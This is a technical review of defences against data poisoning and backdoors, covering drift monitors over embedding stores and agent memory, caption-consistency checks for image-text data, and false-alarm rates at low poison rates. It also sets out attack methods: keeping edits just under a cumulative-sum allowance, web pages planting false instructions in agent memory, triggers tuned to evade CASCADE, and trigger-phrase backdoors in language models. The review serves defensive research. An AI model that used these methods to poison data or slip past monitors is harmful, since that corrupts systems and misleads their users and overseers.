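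A fixed baseline exposes this attack quickly. The table compares the attack with a series of legitimate edits of the same size that turn the vector in unrelated directions. The last column gives the expected distance after t legitimate edits, 1 − (cos 5°)ᵗ.

| Edits | Distance from previous version | Distance from baseline, same direction | Distance from baseline, unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|---|
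| 1 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 | 0.0038 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 0.0152 | 0.0076 |
| 3 | 0.0038 | 0.0341 | 0.0114 |
| 10 | 0.0038 | 0.357 | 0.037 |
| 18 | 0.0038 | 1.000 | 0.066 |

With a threshold of 0.01, the fixed baseline raises an alarm at the attacker's second edit, but also at the third honest edit. The baseline is then out of date, so most later versions of the honest record will also trigger an alarm until the owner accepts a new one. If the owner accepts new baselines without careful review, the attacker can again shift the record a little further each time.

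Real attacks would be less regular because each version has to be readable text, and the attacker can't choose its embedding exactly. A single edit that turned the vector by more than about 8.1° would trigger an alert even in the comparison with the previous version. An attacker who can run the encoder can try several wordings and keep one that moves the vector by a suitable amount.

### Moving the detector's idea of normal

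The same tactic works against detectors that learn from the data they accept. In *ANTIDOTE* (2009), Rubinstein and colleagues studied it for a detector of unusual network traffic. In *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact* (2010), Kloft and Laskov analysed it mathematically for a detector that measures distance from a moving average.

A detector that compares new records only with the current data can miss a large change made in small steps. In a simplified case, the detector accepts any record within a distance r of the average of 1,000 stored records, and each accepted record replaces an old one chosen at random. An attacker who keeps adding records just inside the limit, all in the same direction, moves the average by about r/1,000 each time. After 5,000 records, the average has moved by about 5r, and the detector has accepted every record.

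If the detector instead averages everything it has ever accepted, each new record counts for less than the one before. Starting from n records, m hostile additions move the average by about

r × ln(1 + m/n).

With n = 1,000, moving it by 5r now takes about 147,000 additions. The longer memory forces an attacker to make many more additions, but it also makes the detector slow to accept genuine changes.

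Honest records can limit the attack even when the detector forgets. Suppose they keep arriving around the original centre, and the attacker supplies a share α of all additions. With random replacement, the average stops moving on balance at a distance of

αr / (1 − α).

If the attacker supplies 10% of the additions, the average settles r/9 from where it began, and at 50% it settles r away. A popular subject with many honest contributors is therefore hard to shift, but one persistent attacker could dominate an obscure subject that receives a few documents a year. The calculation also assumes that the honest records don't drift.

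### Adding up small changes

A cumulative-sum test is a compromise between a fixed baseline and a comparison with the previous version. It carries small excesses forward instead of judging each edit alone:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − k).

Here xₜ is the distance between versions t − 1 and t, and k is an allowance for ordinary movement. The test raises an alarm when S exceeds a limit h. Ordinary edits usually bring S back towards zero, so legitimate changes from long ago don't keep affecting the test.

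Suppose ordinary edits average 0.002, and the owner sets k = 0.003 and h = 0.005. Each of the attacker's 5° edits adds about 0.0008 to S, and the seventh triggers the alarm. By then the vector has turned 35°, so this test responds later than the fixed baseline. An attacker who knows k can keep each edit to 4.4°, which never raises S, and turn the vector more than 90° in 21 edits.

The weakness arises because xₜ measures the size of a movement but not its direction. A defender could add up the movements as vectors, so that edits in unrelated directions partly cancel out while edits in a consistent direction accumulate. But legitimate edits can also follow a consistent direction. A shop that gradually shifts its marketing of a helmet from commuting to racing might produce the same path as an attacker pushing the helmet towards racing searches.

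Korycki and Krawczyk describe a related method, the Page–Hinkley test, which accumulates differences between a classifier's current accuracy and its past average. They didn't include it among the five earlier detectors they tested, so their results don't show how a cumulative test performs under poisoning.

### Patterns that a baseline misses

The choice of baseline also determines which patterns a monitor can't detect, however much data it has. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) identifies these patterns for monitors that compare the data in two time windows. Suppose the share of incoming records about some new subject changes over time, while all other records stay the same. The monitor detects no difference if that share has the same average in both windows, even if it varies within them.

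A monitor that compares each week with the week before will miss someone who floods the store every weekend and stops every Monday, because every seven-day window contains the same amount of flooding. More generally, two adjacent sliding windows of length l miss exactly those changes for which f(t) = f(t + l). A more sophisticated drift test wouldn't help, because the comparison doesn't contain the information needed to detect these changes.

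A fixed baseline from before the flooding would expose it, since the later weeks have a higher average. A fixed baseline misses a change only if the later pattern repeats over a period equal to the length of the current window and has the same average as the baseline period. A third kind of monitor compares current data with all earlier data. It misses any variation in the initial reference period as long as f then stays constant at that period's average.

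Hinder and colleagues checked these predictions on simulated streams of 1,000 records, using a permutation test based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table shows results for windows of 100 records. "Missed" means that the smallest p-value in a stream was at least 0.26 in about 90% of runs.

| Pattern | Fixed baseline | Growing baseline | Sliding baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats every 100 records | Missed | Detected | Missed |
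| Varies during the first 100, then steady | Missed | Missed | Detected |
| Varies during the first 100, then repeats | Missed | Detected | Detected |

At least one kind of baseline detected each pattern. Hinder and colleagues show that a combination of monitors misses only the changes that all of them miss, which is a good reason to keep both a fixed and a rolling baseline. They also warn that monitors that compare data only in batches can miss any change that begins and ends within a batch. For example, a nightly snapshot would miss a record that someone altered in the morning and restored by evening, but a log of every write would show both changes.

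A steady slow drift is detectable in principle, because adjacent windows always differ slightly. It goes undetected in practice because each window contains limited data, so the monitor has to ignore small differences that could be due to chance.

Hinder and colleagues also found a use for the blind spots. Water companies can look for leaks by monitoring pipe pressure, but pressure also changes between day and night and at weekends. The detector flagged weekends when it used one-day windows, but one-week windows hid the weekly cycle, so it mainly flagged the leak. The owner of a document store could likewise choose windows that hide a regular upload cycle, though an attacker who knew the schedule could upload at the same times.

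### Attacks on the drift tests

An attacker who controls a large batch can also alter its contents to evade the statistical test. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, tried this on six tests of whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. They made small changes to the items in one set to make the two sets harder for the tests to tell apart. To people, the altered images looked almost identical to the originals.

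The table shows how often the tests still detected the difference. The second column is for MMD with a kernel that a neural network helps to compute. The third counts a success if any of the six tests detected it, and the fourth adds a seventh test with a kernel trained on attacked data. Without an attack, all three methods detected the difference every time.

| Data | MMD with a learned kernel | Any of six tests | Any of seven, including the robust one |
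|---|---|---|---|
| Blob (synthetic) | 13.1% | 84.6% | 89% |
| Gaussian mixture (synthetic) | 25.9% | 73.4% | 73% |
| Higgs (particle physics) | 2.7% | 42.2% | 54% |
| MNIST (digits) | 8.7% | 21.3% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photos) | 18.7% | 42.9% | 95% |

The robust kernel restored most of the lost performance on images but helped much less on the other data. On the Gaussian mixture, the robust kernel alone detected the difference 61% of the time without an attack and almost never during one. Combining tests can also raise the false alarm rate. If six tests each have a false alarm rate of 5% and any one of them can trigger an alarm, the combined rate could be as high as 30%.

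In these experiments, the attacker knew every detail of the tests and could alter every item in one of the two sets. Such an attacker is more like a supplier who delivers a whole dataset than an intruder who edits ten records. The intruder has little need for this attack, because store-level tests are already unlikely to detect ten changes in 100,000 records. Xu and colleagues altered the data directly, so their results don't show how well the attack would work if the tests compared embeddings instead.

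### Tests that tolerate some change

An attacker may sometimes want to cause an alarm. A false one wastes reviewers' time, and an automatic system might respond by retraining on poisoned data. Schrab and Kim (2024), in *Robust Kernel Hypothesis Testing under Data Corruption*, designed a test that limits false alarms even if someone has altered up to r records in any way. An ordinary permutation test raises an alarm when its statistic T exceeds a threshold q. Their test requires

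T > q + 2rΔ,

where Δ is the most that changing one record can alter the statistic.

For MMD with a kernel between 0 and 1 and 1,000 records on each side, Δ is at most √2/1,000, or about 0.0014. Tolerating ten altered records raises the threshold by about 0.028, and tolerating 100 raises it by about 0.28. A complete change like the one in the earlier four-vector example, where the MMD was about 0.76, could still trigger the alarm, but smaller changes would be harder to detect. If r covers every record, the test never raises an alarm.

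This kind of robustness works against a defender who is trying to find a few poisoned records. With r = 10, the test disregards any effect that ten altered records could have. The test is more useful for checking the owner's explanation of a change. If the log shows that routine work affected at most 100 of the sampled records, the owner can set r to 100. An alarm would then suggest that something else had changed too, such as the encoder or records that someone altered without logging it.

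Liu and Briol (2024) discuss a related problem with tests that compare data with a model. No model is exactly right, so such a test will eventually reject it if the sample is large enough. They ask instead whether the data could come from a mild variation of the model. The same reasoning applies to stores in regular use, where a large enough comparison will nearly always find some change, so the owner has to decide how much to tolerate. A limit on the number of altered records isn't enough, because an encoder running at lower precision can change every record slightly.

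### Memory that changes every session

Agent memory has few of the stable reference points that these methods need. An agent may add notes, merge them and rewrite its summaries after every session, so most changes are legitimate, and many alter the text. If each legitimate rewrite turns a summary's embedding by 5° in an unrelated direction, the expected cosine distance from the first version is about 0.32 after 100 sessions. An attacker who turned the embedding by 5° per session in the same direction would pass that distance in ten sessions. A threshold low enough to catch the attacker sooner would eventually flag almost every summary in regular use.

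The log is also less informative because the agent itself writes the notes. If a malicious web page persuades an agent to remember a false instruction, the agent stores it through the normal process with its normal permissions, so signature checks such as those in *MutMem* would accept the note as genuine.

An owner can recover some control by keeping the original notes and having the system rebuild each summary from them instead of repeatedly rewriting the previous version. This prevents small errors or hostile changes from accumulating unseen. The system can also record whether each note came from the user, a web page or another program. A sudden change in the user's delivery address would deserve more suspicion if it came from a web page.

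Different parts of memory also need different baselines. Payment details, permissions and safety instructions should seldom change, so the system can compare them with a fixed version and ask the user to approve any edit. Notes about a current project need a rolling baseline because they are meant to change. An attacker could still plant false information in the project notes, where monitoring is weakest.

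As of October 2026, direct evidence on detecting gradual poisoning in agent memory appears scarce. The closest results come from other settings. Sekar and colleagues compared malicious emails with clean rewrites, and two other teams (Sethi and Kantardzic; Korycki and Krawczyk) studied labelled data streams. None of these experiments followed an agent through many sessions in which its user's real interests changed while an attacker slowly altered its notes. A convincing test would need to do that and count both the poisoned notes the detector caught and the honest ones it flagged.

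## Can an attacker make image and text agree?

A caption check can catch a poisoned record only if its image and text disagree. The attacker usually controls at least one of them, and can avoid a detectable disagreement by keeping the caption true, by altering the image to change its embedding, or by making a false claim that barely changes the text's embedding.

### Captions that are already true

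The truthful-caption attack described earlier, also called a label-consistent attack, puts the trigger only on images whose captions already mention the target, so the training data may contain no mismatch.

BadCLIP keeps the false caption but tunes the trigger so that CLIP already places the triggered image closer to the caption's subject. Chen and colleagues tested the three detectors below against both attacks on CC3M. CASCADE, their own method, compares each caption with one predicted from the image, then looks for captions that resemble the most suspicious ones.

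| Detector | AUROC, label-consistent | FPR at 100% recall | AUROC, BadCLIP | FPR at 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | 0.7864 | 40.26% | 0.9010 | 64.77% |
| Outlier score (DAO) | 0.8274 | 18.94% | 0.9424 | 8.68% |
| CASCADE | 0.9453 | 11.51% | 0.9358 | 15.44% |

CASCADE had an AUROC of 0.9999 and an FPR of about 3% to 4% on each of the other seven attacks, so most of its errors came from these two attacks.

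One likely reason CLIPScore did better than chance against true captions is that the original label-consistent attack also distorts the images. The distortion makes their subject harder to recognise so that the model relies more on the trigger, but it would also weaken the match with the caption. CASCADE's advantage probably comes from its caption test, since an attacker's true captions can be as repetitive as false ones.

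Against BadCLIP, the outlier score did better than CASCADE on both measures, but this may depend on the attack's settings. CASCADE's AUROC against BadCLIP was 0.993 both when the target was a volcano instead of a banana and when the attacker poisoned 2% of the data instead of 0.5%. Chen and colleagues don't explain why the main result was lower.

### An attack designed around CASCADE

Chen and colleagues also designed an adaptive attack on both stages of CASCADE. They tuned a faint trigger to shrink the gap between image and caption by moving each image's CLIP embedding towards the average embedding of the target captions. To defeat the caption test, they replaced the attacker's template captions with paraphrases or freely written descriptions of the target.

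| Captions used with the tuned trigger | AUROC | FPR at 100% recall | Attack success, no defence | Attack success after CASCADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Templates | 0.9577 | 8.76% | 90.26% | 8.49% |
| Paraphrases | 0.9475 | 10.99% | 82.43% | 9.60% |
| Descriptions | 0.9385 | 11.38% | 78.69% | 11.03% |

The paper compares these results with CASCADE's averages over the nine ordinary attacks, an AUROC of 0.9867 and an FPR of 5.79%. By that comparison, the strongest variant roughly doubles the false alarms. But the averages include the label-consistent attack and BadCLIP. Against the seven easier attacks, the average FPR was 3.6%, so the strongest variant roughly triples it. (The paper's text puts the increases at 3.69 to 6.31 percentage points, but its table implies 2.97 to 5.59.)

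CASCADE still detected most of the poison, but these tests don't establish a worst case. BadCLIP, which was not designed to evade CASCADE, gave a lower AUROC and a higher FPR than any of the three adaptive variants.

Chen and colleagues suggest that CASCADE held up because its first stage relies on an external captioning network. The attacker tuned the trigger against CLIP's encoders but not against that network, so making the image and caption agree in CLIP's space didn't fully remove the discrepancy with the captioning network's prediction.

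Another possible explanation is that CASCADE's consistency gap is an absolute difference, so a caption that matches too well also looks suspicious. If the tuned trigger raises the false caption's match score to 0.60 while the predicted caption scores 0.38, the gap is 0.22, far above the 0.05 gap for the clear helmet photo in the earlier example. The published results don't show which explanation is right.

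Each explanation suggests a different untested attack. An attacker could take the captioning network into account, since the default one is public, or could aim for an ordinary match instead of the closest possible one. A defender could respond to the first attack by keeping the choice of network secret. CASCADE worked about equally well with each of five captioning networks against four ordinary attacks, but Chen and colleagues did not test whether a trigger tuned against one network would also work against the others.

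### When people and encoders see different things

BadCLIP and the adaptive attack make an encoder match an image to a false caption, although a person would see that the caption is wrong. In two well-known attacks from 2024, the captions look right to people, but small changes to the pixels make an encoder encode the image as something else.

*Nightshade* (Shan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes one of these attacks, meant to help artists deter companies from training image generators on their work without permission. It can alter a picture of a dog so that it still looks like a dog, but the features a model computes from it are closer to those of a cat. A generator that trains on enough of these pictures with captions about dogs starts to draw cats when a user asks for a dog. Fewer than 100 altered images were enough to corrupt how the generator Stable Diffusion XL drew one subject,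 and the damage spread to related subjects.

*Shadowcast* (Xu, Yao et al., 2024) applied the idea to models that answer questions about images. As few as 50 poisoned examples could make a model confuse one politician with another or describe junk food as healthy. The attack also worked on other model designs and after the images were compressed.

These attacks make it hard to choose an encoder for a caption check. If the defender's encoder represents the altered dog image as a cat, the dog caption will get a low score and the check may catch the record. If the encoder resists the alteration, the image will still match its caption and the record will pass, but it could harm a more vulnerable model trained on it. Against BadCLIP, however, the check works best with an encoder that resists the trigger. A defender could run two very different encoders and inspect the records on which they disagree.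 This approach follows from how the attacks work, but it would need testing, especially since Shadowcast's examples worked on more than one kind of model.

Later work suggests that the alterations can be easier to find than the mismatch. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) describes a detector trained on examples made with the public protection tools and reports that it recognised Nightshade images with 99.98% accuracy. The detector looks for the pattern the tool leaves in the pixels and doesn't need the caption. It needs examples from the tool, so an attacker with a new method would have an advantage at first.

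### Changing only the image

Retrieval stores give the attacker more freedom, because one record can change an answer without retraining any model. *Vis-Poison* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who adds a single edited image and controls no text. The edit changes only the detail that answers a particular question. For example, if the question is "How many toes does a rooster have?", the attacker would alter only the foot.

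The attack exploits the difference between describing an image and answering a question about it. A short description of the photo would mention a rooster but probably not its toes, so the edit hardly affects searches. But when a user asks about the toes, the model bases its answer on the false evidence in the foot.

Liang and colleagues used one model to plan each edit, a second to make it, and the first again to check that the edited image supported the wrong answer. With one attempt per question, they got 4,416 usable images from 6,046 questions. They tested 1,260 of these images on two kinds of system, in stores of up to 30,000 photos. One kind searched model-written captions of the images, and the other compared the question directly with the image embeddings. Both passed only the top-ranked image to the answering model.

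In the largest stores, the attack succeeded for between 40.16% and 65.40% of questions, depending on the models used. It counted as a success only if the system retrieved the edited image and gave the attacker's answer. When the models could already answer correctly, the edited image still changed the answer 62.4% of the time on average. The stores consisted of general photos, so an edited picture of a rare bird may have had few similar images to compete with. A real store that also held the original photo would be harder to attack.

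The researchers did not report a direct test of image-text similarity, and such a test would be of little use in these two systems. In the first, the caption is generated from the edited image, so comparing the two mostly checks whether the captioning model described the image accurately. In the second, the image has no caption. The check needs text from an independent source, such as an encyclopedia article that gives the number of toes a rooster has.

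The paper did test other defences on 180 of the edited images. A forgery detector called TruFor blocked seven (3.89%), and screening the generated captions for malicious instructions and false facts blocked 41 (22.78%). Giving the answering model three retrieved images instead of one reduced the attack's success rate from 70.6% to 63.1% in cases where the edited image ranked first.

Embedding drift would also be hard to use here. In a sample of 180 pairs, 98.9% of the edited images were within a cosine distance of 0.2 of their originals. A distance of 0.2 corresponds to an angle of about 37°, which is not tiny, but an innocent crop or a different photo of the same bird might also move an embedding a long way. A file hash would reveal that an existing image had been replaced, but it wouldn't help with a newly added one.

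### Changing only the text

Many websites control images more tightly than the descriptions, tags and captions attached to them. In *Hidden in the Metadata*, Edemacu and Shokri (2026) tested an attack called MM-MEPA that alters only this text, not the image.

MM-MEPA treats the caption check as a constraint. A language model writes several false captions, and the attacker selects the one closest to the user's expected question among those that satisfy

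cos(v, c) ≥ τ,

where v is the image's embedding, c is the caption's and τ is the lowest match the attacker will accept. If the defender uses the same encoder and a threshold no higher than τ, every selected caption passes. The attacker in the experiments didn't know which encoder the system used, so success also depended on similar encoders giving similar scores.

Edemacu and Shokri tested four encoders and two answering models on two collections of questions about images, MMQA and WebQA. Their headline success rate of 91% came from MMQA with the SigLIP encoder, which retrieved the right image for only 15.2% of those questions before the attack. With the other three encoders, the success rate on MMQA ranged from 36.6% to 53.0%.

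Even these figures may be too high. An attack counted as successful if the model's answer appeared in the false caption, which can happen by coincidence. With SigLIP on WebQA, the attack counted as successful for about a quarter of all questions, although the false caption was retrieved for only 11.4%. The fall in accuracy is a better measure, and it was large. With the OpenCLIP encoder and the LLaVA model, accuracy fell from 59.1% to 38.7% on MMQA and from 39.4% to 6.3% on WebQA.

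The researchers tested a similarity check on MMQA by comparing each image's cosine similarity to its clean caption with its similarity to its poisoned one. The two sets of scores overlapped heavily for all four encoders. The researchers concluded that the check was insufficient, though they gave no recall or false positive rate. Rewording the users' questions didn't help much either.

### False reports on real scans

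The same weakness is more serious in medicine, where a small change to a report can alter a diagnosis. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes M³Att, an attack on systems that compare a patient's scan with stored scans and give the closest one, with its report, to a language model. M³Att makes faint changes to a stored scan to move it near the centre of a group of similar scans, where many searches will find it. It also rewrites the scan's report, for example by changing "unremarkable" to "suspicious density" or "acute" to "chronic".

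The search compares only images, so the false text doesn't affect the record's ranking. An attacker can keep the text close to an ordinary report and change only the severity, the diagnosis or the recommended follow-up.

One of the seven defences tested was a filter that removed records whose image and report had a low cosine similarity. On a collection of chest X-rays, it reduced the share of searches with at least one poisoned record in the top five from 75.87% to 57.89%. The paper describes the attack's success as "largely unchanged", but this was the largest reduction any of the seven defences achieved for the top five. For the top result alone, the share fell only from 32.56% to 29.87%. The published comparison doesn't include how many unpoisoned records the filter removed.

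People also had trouble spotting the false reports. Two doctoral students in medicine looked for poisoned texts in a pool of 200. Their average F1 score was 0.09 when two texts were poisoned and 0.49 when 20 were. F1 combines the share of poisoned texts they found with the share of texts they flagged that were actually poisoned, and a perfect score is 1. The test was small, and the published description mentions only the texts, so the students might have done better if they had also seen the scans.

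### Does false text do more harm than a false image?

*Vis-Poison* and *Hidden in the Metadata* each changed either the image or the text. *Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) varied both in a benchmark called QIMG-7. It contains 110 factual questions, each paired with clean or false text and with a clean image or one of seven altered versions, which gives 16 combinations per question and 1,760 in total.

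Two of the seven alterations create an ordinary mismatch between image and text by giving the image a false caption or replacing it with an image from another question. The others change part of the scene, print a false claim on the picture, add a small patch, blend in another image or copy another image's style. The benchmark starts after retrieval, so it measures how the evidence affects answers but not whether a search would find it.

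False text did far more damage than altered images. When the main model, GPT-4o-mini, received both text and images, its average score for factual support was 0.908 with clean text and 0.490 with false text. It scored about 0.77 when answering from memory, so using the poisoned evidence was worse than ignoring it. Across this system and three others that decided which evidence to trust, false text with a clean image lowered the average score by 9.3 to 42.4 points on a 100-point scale. Altered images with clean text changed the average by at most 2.6 points.

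This result seems to conflict with the success of Vis-Poison because the two experiments used images differently. Most QIMG-7 questions could be answered from text, and the model received up to five passages but only one image. Vis-Poison used questions about visible details and gave the model no text. Altered images are therefore most dangerous when they are the model's main evidence.

Eletter and colleagues did not include a direct image-text similarity check among their main defences. Their best system compared answers based on memory, on text alone and on text with images, then chose between them. Its average score was 0.816, against 0.800 for a simpler system that judged only whether the text was reliable, a difference within the margin of error. Neither system examined the image's pixels when deciding what to trust. A similarity check would probably catch many of the swapped images,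 but it couldn't detect five false passages that agreed with the picture's general subject.

### Left, right and "not"

Some false captions pass without any tuning, because CLIP-like encoders respond weakly to the way words combine. For example, "left lung collapsed, right lung clear" and "right lung collapsed, left lung clear" use the same words to describe different findings. CLIP's text encoder takes account of word order, but its training does little to separate the embeddings of these two captions. It learns to pick the right caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones, and recognising "lung" is usually enough to do that.

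Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Winoground*, a set of 400 puzzles. Each has two images and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". CLIP chose the right caption for both images in 30.75% of the puzzles. Random guessing would get 25% right, and people got 89.5% right.

Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2023), in *When and Why Vision-Language Models Behave Like Bags-of-Words*, built a much larger test. CLIP did only slightly better than chance at telling "the horse is eating the grass" from "the grass is eating the horse". Training CLIP with word-swapped captions as wrong answers improved the results. However, Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023) showed in *SugarCrepe* that models could solve many tests of this kind without using the image, because wrong captions such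 as the one about grass eating a horse are implausible. Some of the improvement may therefore come from recognising implausible sentences. That wouldn't help a model tell a collapsed left lung from a collapsed right lung, because both are plausible.

Vision-language models have particular trouble with left and right. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023), in *What's "Up" with Vision-Language Models?*, photographed objects in different positions and asked 18 models to choose the correct description. One model that came close to human performance on a standard question-answering test scored 56% on this task, compared with 99% for people.

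Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, tested models on 79,000 negation examples, including medical images, and found that they still often performed no better than chance. Fine-tuning CLIP on millions of captions with negation raised its accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28%. Such training can reduce the weakness, but a defender shouldn't assume that a recent encoder is free of it.

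Lin, Pathak and colleagues (*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, 2024) asked a question-answering model whether an image showed what a caption described and used the probability of "yes" as the score. This worked better than CLIPScore on captions with complex relations, including those in Winoground.

The *Vis-Poison* results are indirect evidence of what models could do in 2026. Six recent models answered 83.6% of the questions correctly on average with the original images, compared with 49.3% without an image, so they can use small visual details when a question asks about them. When the images were edited, the models gave the attacker's answer for 86.9% of edits to colour, but only 58.0% of edits to the number of objects and 53.9% of edits to the layout. Some of the object-number and layout edits may have been less convincing, but the pattern fits the older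 finding that position is harder for models than colour.

A defender could use such a model to break a caption into separate claims and ask about each one. Asking "Which lung has collapsed?" tests a caption more closely than a single similarity score for the whole report. It would also take much more computation for a large store, and the model could still accept a false caption. In the medical tests, GPT-5 scored 81.24% on multiple-choice questions about one set of X-rays when the records were clean, on a scale where guessing scores 0. It scored 44.44% on questions where the search had returned a poisoned record. The two figures cover different sets of questions, but they suggest that even a capable model doesn't reliably reject a plausible false report.

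### Does a more careful attack become weaker?

Defenders can argue that each check makes it harder for an attacker to create a strong, consistent signal, because a false caption must match the image, vary in wording and resemble honest text. The adaptive tests on CASCADE partly support this. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 90.26% of the time with template captions and 78.69% with varied descriptions. Chen and colleagues explain that varied descriptions give the model a less consistent pattern to learn.

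Restrictions also limited attacks on retrieval stores. For more than a quarter of questions, Liang and colleagues' first edit didn't produce a usable image. M³Att's subtle changes to reports and scans lowered performance across the medical tasks by only 8.78% on average, partly because most searches didn't return a poisoned record first.

But an attacker facing CASCADE cares about how often the attack works after filtering, and that rate rose from 8.49% with template captions to 11.03% with descriptions. The nine ordinary attacks averaged 0.12%. The rate rose even though the varied captions weakened the backdoor, because they helped more of the poison survive filtering.

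BadCLIP is also evidence against a fixed trade-off. When no defence was used, it succeeded 98.85% of the time, almost as often as a plain visible patch, and it was much harder to detect with CLIPScore and CASCADE. MM-MEPA likewise kept its captions close to the images and still removed most of the correct answers on WebQA.

The defender's argument is stronger when the checks look for different things. CASCADE did better against the label-consistent attack and the outlier score did better against BadCLIP, so an attacker would find it harder to evade both. The studies mostly tested defences one at a time, so it is unclear how much an attack would weaken if it had to evade several at once. Each extra check would also wrongly flag some honest records.

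## How many false alarms when poisoned records are rare?

An investigator looking at a flagged record wants to know how likely it is to be poisoned. The false positive rate (FPR) can't answer this alone, because the share of flags that are correct, called precision, also depends on how common the poison is. If a share π of the records is poisoned,

precision = (π × recall) / (π × recall + (1 − π) × FPR).

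When π is tiny, even a low FPR can produce far more false alarms than there are poisoned records.

### Three million pairs

Chen and colleagues reported that CASCADE, their caption check, had an average false positive rate of 5.79% at 100% recall. The table applies that rate to 3 million image-caption pairs, about the size of the CC3M dataset.

| Poisoned pairs | Share of the data | Honest pairs flagged | Flags that are correct |
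|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 | 0.5% | 173,000 | 8.0% |
| 300 | 0.01% | 174,000 | 0.17% |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 174,000 | 0.0017% |

Chen and colleagues ran their main tests at 0.5%. The two lower rates come from *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021), in which Carlini and Terzis trained CLIP models on poisoned copies of CC3M. With 300 poisoned pairs, their backdoor worked 50% of the time. With three, they could make a model give one particular picture the label they chose, out of 1,000 possible labels, 40% of the time.

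At full recall, a flag still multiplies the odds that a record is poisoned by 1/0.0579, or about 17. At a poisoning rate of 0.01%, the chance rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 580, which may justify a second look but is far from proof of tampering. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each flagged pair would need about 480 hours to find the 300 poisoned ones. For half the flags to be correct, the FPR would have to fall to about 0.01%.

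### A high AUROC with many false alarms

A detector can have a high AUROC and still raise many false alarms. CLIPScore had an AUROC of 0.9964 against BadNets, an attack that adds a small patch to each poisoned image, but catching every poisoned pair meant also flagging 34.11% of the clean ones.

Both figures are computed from the same ranking. Each poisoned pair's position in it can be measured by the share of honest pairs that look more suspicious than it does. The average of these shares is 1 − AUROC, here 0.36%, and the largest is the FPR at 100% recall, here 34.11%. A few well-hidden poisoned pairs can therefore raise the FPR that high while barely changing the AUROC.

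The average also limits how many poisoned pairs can be hard to find. With an AUROC of 0.9964, at most 3.6% of them can rank below a tenth or more of the honest pairs, so a defender willing to miss that many could keep the FPR to 10% or less. If the attacker had planted 15,000 pairs, up to 540 would remain, which is more than Carlini and Terzis needed for their backdoor, but only about 11 would remain out of 300. The recall a defender needs depends on the size of the attack, which the defender doesn't know.

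### Would the rate carry over?

Chen and colleagues tested no poisoning rate below 0.3%, so the lower rows of the table depend on an assumption. The true FPR at 0.01% could be lower than 5.79%, because the hardest pair to detect among 300 poisoned pairs is probably easier to detect than the hardest among 15,000.

It could also be higher, because CASCADE compares captions with those of the most suspicious pairs, and rarer poison would leave more honest pairs in that group. In the BadNets test, about 363 of the 400 most suspicious pairs were poisoned and 37 were honest. If the poison were 50 times rarer, the same part of the ranking would contain about seven poisoned pairs and 37 honest ones, so 84% would be honest, which exceeds the 80% contamination that Chen and colleagues tested. That is only about 44 pairs, and CASCADE normally uses 100, so it would have to go further down the ranking,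 where honest pairs are even more common.

Huang and colleagues tested the outlier score at the lower rate, against a patch attack that poisoned 0.01% of CC3M. With their better image encoder, they reported an FPR of 0.25% at 95% recall. In 3 million pairs, that means 285 correct flags and about 7,500 false ones, a precision of 3.7%. With their other encoder, the FPR was 22.91%, and the precision would be about 0.04%.

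### When the attacker needs a fixed number

Precision falls as a dataset grows if the attacker doesn't need to add more poison. Carlini and Terzis found that 300 poisoned pairs worked about equally well in datasets of 50,000 to 3 million pairs. At CASCADE's FPR, precision would be 9.4% in the smallest of these datasets and 0.17% in the largest. With only 75 poisoned pairs, the attack worked well in datasets of up to a million pairs but less well in larger ones.

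*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in language models. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They gave the larger models proportionally more training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

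One hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The researchers considered an attack successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which increases as text becomes less predictable, by more than 50. By the end of training, the trigger raised it by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training tokens.

Judging by the study's numbers, screening would be hard, though the study did not test detectors. If the average document had 1,000 tokens, the largest model's training set would contain 260 million documents. A detector that caught all 250 poisoned documents with a false positive rate of 0.1% would also flag about 260,000 clean ones.

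Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and the researchers did not test whether these backdoors would survive the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In a smaller experiment, a backdoor that switched the output from English to German gradually weakened as training continued on clean text. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the researchers fine-tuned existing models to obey harmful requests containing a trigger. In its account of the study, Anthropic says it is unclear whether this pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours.

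Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours defenders, because the attacker has to choose the poisoned samples before the defender inspects the data and the trained model. This advantage is smaller if each inspection produces hundreds of thousands of false alarms.

### Why honest images and captions disagree

Most captions in large web datasets come from alt text, which website owners write to stand in for an image when a browser can't display it or a visitor uses a screen reader. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) cites a survey of the million most popular websites, which found that 22.1% of home-page images had no alt text and 10.9% of those with alt text had something uninformative, such as "blank". Many owners write alt text to rank higher in search results. A shop might give its helmet photo only a brand name and "free delivery", and CLIP would probably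 give the pair a low score unless it had learned to recognise the brand.

Some writers deliberately pair an image with text that doesn't match it. A joke about perfect beach weather may accompany a picture of a storm, and a news site may illustrate an article about interest rates with a stock photo of a couple at a kitchen table. But Hong and colleagues found that images from stock-photo websites passed a CLIP filter at much higher rates than average, perhaps because the agencies describe their pictures carefully for buyers. A mismatch is more likely when another site reuses a stock photo with its own text.

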